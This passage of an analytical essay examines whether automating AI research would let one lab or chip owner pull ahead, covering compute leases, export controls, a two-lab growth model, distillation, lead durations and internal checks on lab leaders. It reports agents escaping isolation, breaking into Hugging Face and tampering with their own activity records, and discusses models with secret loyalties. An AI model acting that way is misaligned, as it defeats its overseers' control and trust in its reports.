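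The chip owner might still refuse to rent at 100. The example covers one year, but a lab that gets extra chips now may find improvements that keep it ahead for longer. An owner that expected this could decide that denying a rival the chips was worth more than the rent. Ownership could therefore turn automated research into a lasting lead for Google or another integrated company, even if an independent lab had the better model at first.

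Owners haven't generally behaved this way so far. Google even planned to raise its cloud business's share of machine-learning compute to slightly more than half in 2026. Microsoft supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies either don't expect research to produce a decisive lead soon or find it hard to turn away such large customers.

SpaceX has been more selective about which chips it rents out. It rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, but it rented out only part of the newer Colossus 2, where it trained its next model, Grok 5. By mid-2026 its own lab still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice as many as at the end of 2025. SpaceX could therefore earn rent from a rival while expanding its own research. If its lab comes to need all the chips, it could take them back with 90 days' notice.

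Owning chips doesn't guarantee that a company's lab gets them. Meta had more chips at the end of 2025 than OpenAI used, but it probably used about half of them to recommend posts and advertisements, which bring in most of its income. It has also agreed to rent chips from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. If a company with both chips and a lab doesn't have a competitive model, it may earn more by renting out its chips or using them for advertising.

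### When acceleration needs the rest of the supply chain

Who gains also depends on whether AI can accelerate its own progress through software alone. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a software-only acceleration would give most power to the owners of existing chips and the best algorithms. A new frontier model takes about three months to train, whereas better chip designs take many months to reach production and new factories take years. A lab could therefore move far ahead before chip makers could respond. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI compute is, and that one country or even one company might end up with most of the power.

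The argument depends on software having a lot of room to improve. Forethought estimates that its efficiency could increase about a trillionfold (twelve orders of magnitude) before reaching physical limits. This estimate is very uncertain and is partly based on a comparison with how much computation a human brain needs for learning.

If software alone is not enough, the lab has to share power. It may need AI to design better chips, which would give influence to companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would then matter along with the United States. If progress also required far more chips, countries that could build factories and power stations quickly would gain, including China and the Gulf states. Forethought expects power to be most widely spread in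 this last case.

It also describes a mixed scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. The leading lab would hardly need anyone else for a while, but it would then have to wait for more or better chips, and chipmakers could charge high prices.

Forethought treats the owners of chips and algorithms as one group, which fits Google much better than Anthropic or OpenAI, whose chips belong to other companies. If the acceleration took only a few months, a lab with secure leases until 2031 could use its chips throughout almost as if it owned them, but a lab whose supplier could withdraw on 90 days' notice might lose them when it needed them most.

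A chip owner might break even a long contract if it thought the lead in AI was at stake. A court could order it to pay damages, but perhaps only after the lab renting the chips had lost its chance to lead. An owner with its own frontier lab would be the most tempted. But breaking the contract would also risk its reputation with every other customer, so the danger seems serious only if the owner expects a very large gain.

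Chip makers can gain even without a new kind of acceleration. When labs bid up the price of renting chips, cloud companies want more of them, and Nvidia can charge more. Part of the profit then moves from data centre owners to Nvidia, or to TSMC if its factories are the tighter limit on supply. Google's TPUs give Nvidia some competition. SemiAnalysis estimates that the newest ones cost 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200s, which have similar computing power on paper.

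### Governments

Governments can overrule all these bargains because they decide who may buy chips, build data centres and connect them to the grid. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia made weaker versions, such as the H800 and H20, for that market. Such rules can make chips scarce at any price for the affected buyers, while leaving other buyers with fewer rival bidders. In the example, if the second lab could not legally rent the cluster and the next permitted lab would pay only 60, the leader could keep up to 40 instead of 20.

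Chips also need electricity, so the owner of a site with a grid connection may be in a stronger position than someone who has chips but no power for them. In June 2026 America's Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, IBTimes UK reports. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. It also reportedly agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this. The generators would make it less dependent on the grid, but it would still need land, fuel and permits.

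A government can also restrict the models directly. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), Jan Karstens of the software company Avantra says that Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from its top models in the summer of 2026, and could only comply in time by switching them off for everyone. A ban on sales alone would cut a lab's revenue but leave its chips free for research, whereas a refusal to connect a new data centre would limit both revenue and research.

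## Whether the leading lab's advantage grows, shrinks or changes hands

Whether automation widens a lead depends on how many chips each lab has, whether better algorithms make further improvements easier to find, and how quickly the leader's discoveries reach other labs.

### Two labs and a simple rule

Suppose that each lab's algorithmic efficiency, A, follows one rule:

growth rate of A = compute × A^m

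If m is above zero, a lab with better algorithms also improves them faster, and its progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips. If m is below zero, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the help from better algorithms. The rule is only an illustration, and it assumes that progress is proportional to compute and that neither lab learns from the other.

The leader starts with A = 2 and the follower with A = 1. Each has one unit of compute, which makes efficiency grow at a rate of 100% a year when A is 1. Compounded continuously, that rate would raise efficiency 2.7-fold in a year, close to the usual estimate of threefold.

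| m | Leader's growth rate at the start | Follower's growth rate at the start | Leader's A after a year | Follower's A after a year | Ratio after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 71% | 100% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 141% | 100% | 23.3 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

The leader's advantage, measured as a ratio, shrinks when m is −0.5, stays the same when m is 0 and grows when m is 0.5. Yet the follower never falls further behind in time. When m is 0.5, it reaches the leader's starting point after about seven months and every later level seven months after the leader did. The ratio grows because the leader makes more and more progress in seven months.

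In the earlier example, automation halved the lead in calendar time because both labs sped up at the same moment. Here, each lab speeds up only when its own algorithms have improved enough. The rule can't hold for long at m = 0.5, because the leader's efficiency would become infinite after 17 months.

A follower can make up for worse algorithms with more chips. At m = 0.5, it closes the gap if it has more than 1.41 times the leader's compute. With 1.5 times as much, it overtakes the leader after about 14 months. With 1.3 times as much, it falls further behind, and after a year the leader is 2.9 times as efficient as the follower. If progress rose only with the square root of compute, the follower would need more than twice the leader's compute to catch up.

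At m = −0.5, the labs' starting positions gradually stop mattering, and the lab with the most compute gains a lasting lead. Two labs with equal compute end up level, and a lab with half its rival's compute ends up a quarter as efficient, even if it started ahead.

The September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses a rule of the same form for a lab that has fully automated its research. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research gives an exponent of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then makes growth 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The paper assumes that efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months and calculates that growth would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

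If a second lab in that calculation has the same compute as the leader but half the efficiency, it starts almost six months behind and stays that far behind. But by the time the leader's growth is ten times as fast, the leader is about 37 times as efficient as the follower. The follower would need 31% more compute than the leader to stop the efficiency ratio from widening at the start.

The exponent is very uncertain. It is positive only if the return to research effort is above 1, and for two of the three subfields the 90% interval for that return extends below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who published papers, which may miss work in neighbouring fields. The calculation also ignores limits on data and experiment compute. The available evidence therefore doesn't establish whether a lead in efficiency would widen or shrink if labs had equal compute.

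### What a rival can copy

Labs learn from each other, often from very little information. A lab that knows something is possible can put much more effort into finding out how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several labs released similar models within months, some using several times less training compute.

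A leader that withholds its best model can hide both its methods and the fact that they work. Once a result is known, automation probably helps the follower, because reproducing it is a well-specified task, the kind that agents do best. The follower could have agents test many guesses about what the leader did. It would still need chips for those tests and perhaps three months to train a new model, during which the leader would make further progress.

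The leader can also copy others. Large labs read academic papers and can study any model whose developer publishes it. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides learn equally from each other.

Researchers who change jobs also carry knowledge both to and from the leading labs. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but many more have probably moved to the labs with the most chips and the highest pay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, roughly twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for local prices. Automation would reduce how much knowledge departing staff carry if fewer people knew how the research worked and agents recorded most of the details in files too long to memorise. But the most useful knowledge may be easy to remember, such as which approach succeeded and which ones failed, and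 it could save a rival a great deal of compute.

A rival can also question a released model and train its own model on the answers, a practice often called distillation. DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model, training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on a test of advanced science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 33.8% on the science test.

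Training on a stronger model's outputs doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's ability. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that the practice lets a lab match a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The lab still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself, and models trained this way may do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work.

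A lab that withheld its best model would stop rivals from training on that model's answers, although they could still train on answers from the older models it sold. Regulation might have a similar effect. American AI companies want Washington to restrict Chinese labs' use of American models' outputs, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make training on these outputs slower and more expensive without ending it. It describes every Western advance as another teacher for Chinese labs, but that holds only for advances whose results outsiders can use.

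A rival can steal a model even if the lab never releases it. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the finished model without discovering how to make it. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's weights. Withholding a model makes it a more valuable target, because nobody can buy or imitate it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, so a country with few chips could run fewer copies than the lab it stole from.

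Automation would leave fewer employees for a spy to bribe, but it would give many agents access to the lab's code and discoveries. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They were seeking Hugging Face's information, not leaking OpenAI's, but agents with that kind of access could also carry secrets out of a lab. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that governments consider requiring some automated research systems to run on networks without internet access, partly to stop weights and discoveries from escaping.

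In the two-lab example with m = 0.5 and A at 2 and 1, the leader's yearly growth rate is 41 percentage points higher than the follower's, so copying has to add 41 points to the follower's rate to stop the ratio from widening. Once both labs are four times as efficient, it has to add 83 points. Copying must therefore speed up along with the leader's research. Agents that reconstruct results might keep up, but people will not change jobs or publish papers ten times as often.

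### How long leads have lasted so far

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. From February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model spent about seven weeks at the top, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These figures are for models, so a lab that replaced its own leading model would have led for longer than either model did.

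Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly a leader's abilities become widely available. Between January and late May 2026, Epoch AI found, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Epoch counted an open model as caught up if it did not score significantly worse than the closed one. If it had to score higher, the lag was six months.

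Tests of cyber capabilities give similar results. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 with older versions of Claude and put it four to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. It also lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, in which open models were about seven months behind.

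| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyber, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |

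The true lags are probably longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at its release, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

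These rankings also leave out models that labs use only internally. Anthropic used Mythos before releasing it, and during that time a published index could not show how far ahead the company was. If the leading lab stopped releasing its best models, it could fall in the rankings while its real lead grew.

All these figures come from a period when people still directed the research and labs sold most of their best models within months. Followers could hire people who knew the methods and train on recent models' answers. Both would be harder if the leader fully automated its research and withheld its best models. Even if the lag stayed at six months, it would matter more once a leader could make several years' worth of progress in that time.

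There is no clear sign yet that partial automation has lengthened the lags. Epoch AI's estimate for open models rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026, but AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Neither change is large, and agents took over much of the coding only recently.

### The case for a lasting lead

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Extreme power concentration* that the first project to automate AI research might rapidly pull ahead. Competitors could automate their own research later, but if they were far enough behind, or the leader's first gain was large enough, the leader's advantage might last.

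The two-lab calculation supports part of this argument. With a positive exponent and equal compute, a lag of six months could turn a twofold lead in efficiency into a 37-fold one. The leader could then run many more research agents, or much better ones, on each chip. It could also offer customers a product that no rival could match and use the revenue to reserve more chips.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* focuses more on how such a lead would affect the balance of power. Its 22 authors include the modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that automating AI research would give a company a major competitive edge, and warn that the checks between states, between companies and within each of them work "only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A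 state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

They don't predict that one lab will win, and they list the spread of technology as something that could preserve those checks. They also note that progress must eventually slow as software approaches physical limits. In the two-lab example, that slowdown would make m negative, and a follower with as many chips would then catch up. A lab could do far more with a lead that lasts five years than with one that lasts five months.

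80,000 Hours raises a similar objection to its own argument. The acceleration might never begin, or it might end quickly and let other labs catch up. Progress might also come to depend less on expensive training runs and more on using more computing power when models answer questions, which would let more companies compete at the frontier.

A leader might therefore need to turn a temporary advantage into something its rivals can't copy. 80,000 Hours describes an imaginary company, Apex AI, that automates its research in 2029. Its competitors follow within months. By then Apex has used its head start to win three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees all American AI development, and it supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. The scenario shows how a lead of a few months could have lasting effects, though it isn't evidence that this will happen. A leader could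 also try to make its advantage last by signing long contracts for most of the chips available over the next few years.

Government rules could also preserve a lead. The September paper recommends that policymakers prepare ways to slow automated research if safety requires it, but warns that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. That company would then stay ahead even if its research was no better. A government might instead act against the leader, and the paper notes that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rival states to threaten or take pre-emptive action.

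### When chips outweigh a head start

Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in whether a company can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI doubts that any mixture of clever research, copying and distillation can fully make up for a gap of that size. It adds that labs with more chips can run more of the best agents on their own research, so their models could pull further ahead even if the ratio of their chips to their rivals' stayed the same.

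Automation could make this advantage very large. The supplement to the September paper estimates how many researchers a company could replace if its models worked at an expert's level and cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day. That would be enough to replace about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

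By the same calculation, a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's chips would have 2 million automated researchers, still far more researchers than any company employs. OpenAI's additional 18 million might add little if they duplicated one another's work. The smaller lab would suffer more from being able to run only a tenth as many experiments.

Compute alone hasn't determined how capable past models were. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times the compute of GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, yet Grok 4 scored 147 on the capabilities index and GPT-5 scored 150. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released six months after Grok 4, scored 148 with less than an eightieth of Grok 4's compute. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, the scores overlap within their margins of error, and Kimi's developers could learn from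 everything released in those six months. Still, xAI clearly didn't gain a lead in proportion to the compute it used.

Chip owners also need people or agents who know how to use the chips. That need matters less if every lab can get good research agents cheaply. But if the lab that makes the best agents keeps them to itself, a company with more chips could spend much more than the leader and still remain behind. Chip owners therefore have reason to want the leading labs to keep selling their best models.

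### Rivals a few months behind

The main evidence that competition will continue is that past leads have been short. If freely available models stay about half a year behind, then about six months after the first lab automates its research, anyone with enough chips could download an agent that can automate AI research. Several companies might then be automating their research at once, just as several built reasoning models soon after o1 was released.

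Followers can also weaken the leader by taking its customers. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, so a business can use a cheaper one for routine coding. If cheap models take the ordinary work, the leader has to pay for its chips with revenue from the fewer customers who need the smartest model.

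Epoch AI notes that OpenRouter gives a distorted picture of the market because most people who use Claude get it elsewhere. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the quarter when Axios published its report. A cheap model that wins routine work is a commercial rival, but its developer may still be unable to keep up in research. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

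The half-year lag depends partly on what the leaders release, and would probably lengthen if they withheld their best models for a year. Several companies that now publish open models could also stop doing so. Meta argued strongly for openness in 2024 but has since moved towards closed models, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same.

Rivalry between labs could continue in two forms. If m is close to zero, the labs stay close together in capability and leadership passes from one to another, as it does now. If m is well above zero, the labs might stay only months apart while each new model was far better than the last. A customer could then find the second-best model almost useless for a few months, even though its developer caught up soon afterwards. Such a short but valuable lead gives a lab the most reason to withhold its model or to use it to gain something permanent.

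Of the three outcomes, continued rivalry needs the fewest changes from what we observe today. It becomes less likely if one lab fully automates its research well before the others, keeps the results private and has as many chips as its closest competitor. No lab is known to have met the first condition.

### Fewer people who can object

Even if no lab pulled far ahead, automation could change who holds power inside each one. Large projects have always needed many people, and leaders have had to persuade them that the work was acceptable. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. 80,000 Hours argues that AI workforces could make big projects possible without the agreement of so many people. As agents replaced a lab's employees, a very small number of people might control an enormous amount of labour.

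Employees can restrain a lab's leaders by refusing an instruction, arguing against it, warning the public or resigning. Their objections matter partly because the company can't easily replace them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff used their power to protect the chief executive, so employees don't always restrain the person in charge. But a board or chief executive that depended on AI agents instead of employees could have ignored its staff.

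Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows another limit on staff leverage. It publicised his warning but probably didn't slow the company's research. Staff have leverage when many might leave together, or when one of them has knowledge that nobody else has. Automation removes the leverage of a mass departure early. It may strengthen the leverage of unique knowledge for a while, since the few people who still direct the agents become more valuable. But a small group is also easier to pay off, pressure or replace with loyal people.

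With fewer people involved, a leader could more easily do something that most employees would oppose. 80,000 Hours describes models with secret loyalties, which appear to behave normally but further the interests of one person or group. Today, anyone who wanted to build such a loyalty into a widely used model would have to hide it from the many people who prepare the training data, train the model and test it. If agents did all that work under one executive's direction, there might be nobody else in a position to notice it.

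Customers are a weaker check, because most of them care about price and quality. But they can leave, and because they depend on a model, they have reason to ask how it works and what the company does with it. By using a released model, they also find problems that its developer missed or didn't mention. A lab that kept its best models for its own research would lose that outside testing along with the revenue. Anthropic relies enough on a few large customers that they could put real pressure on its management today if they acted together.

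Others could still restrain a leading lab. Investors could withhold money, although Anthropic's founders have a majority of votes on ordinary matters. A chip supplier could end a contract, but it might do so to help its own lab. A government could intervene, and automation would make that easier in one respect. An official who took over a lab today would need its researchers to keep working, whereas a lab run by AI agents could continue under new control with hardly anyone's consent. That could allow a government to stop a reckless company, but it could also let a few officials take the company's power for themselves.

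The same abundance of AI labour could make scrutiny much better. Agents could read every change to a model's training, compare what a company told its board with its internal records, and test for hidden loyalties, all far more thoroughly than people have time to. They wouldn't get tired or have shares in the company to protect. A lab could also use the money it saved on engineers to hire more oversight staff, each with agents to help. The September paper suggests that governments require reports on research automation and consider placing independent auditors inside some companies. It also suggests giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI systems that can detect and document abuses.

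So far, agents aren't reliable enough to do the auditing alone. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with the records of their own activity, and reliable oversight by AI systems is an unsolved problem, according to the September paper. If people do less of the research, they may also lose the expertise they need to judge whether the auditing agents are right.

Even perfectly reliable auditing agents would do little to restrain a lab's leaders if the leaders could change the agents' instructions or switch them off. Leaders can't easily control employees this way, which is part of why employees are a useful check. Agents could take over some of that role if an independent board, auditor or regulator chose what the agents examined and received their reports directly. The lab would also have to give the agents access to its unreleased models and internal records, which labs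 have so far shared with outsiders only on their own terms.
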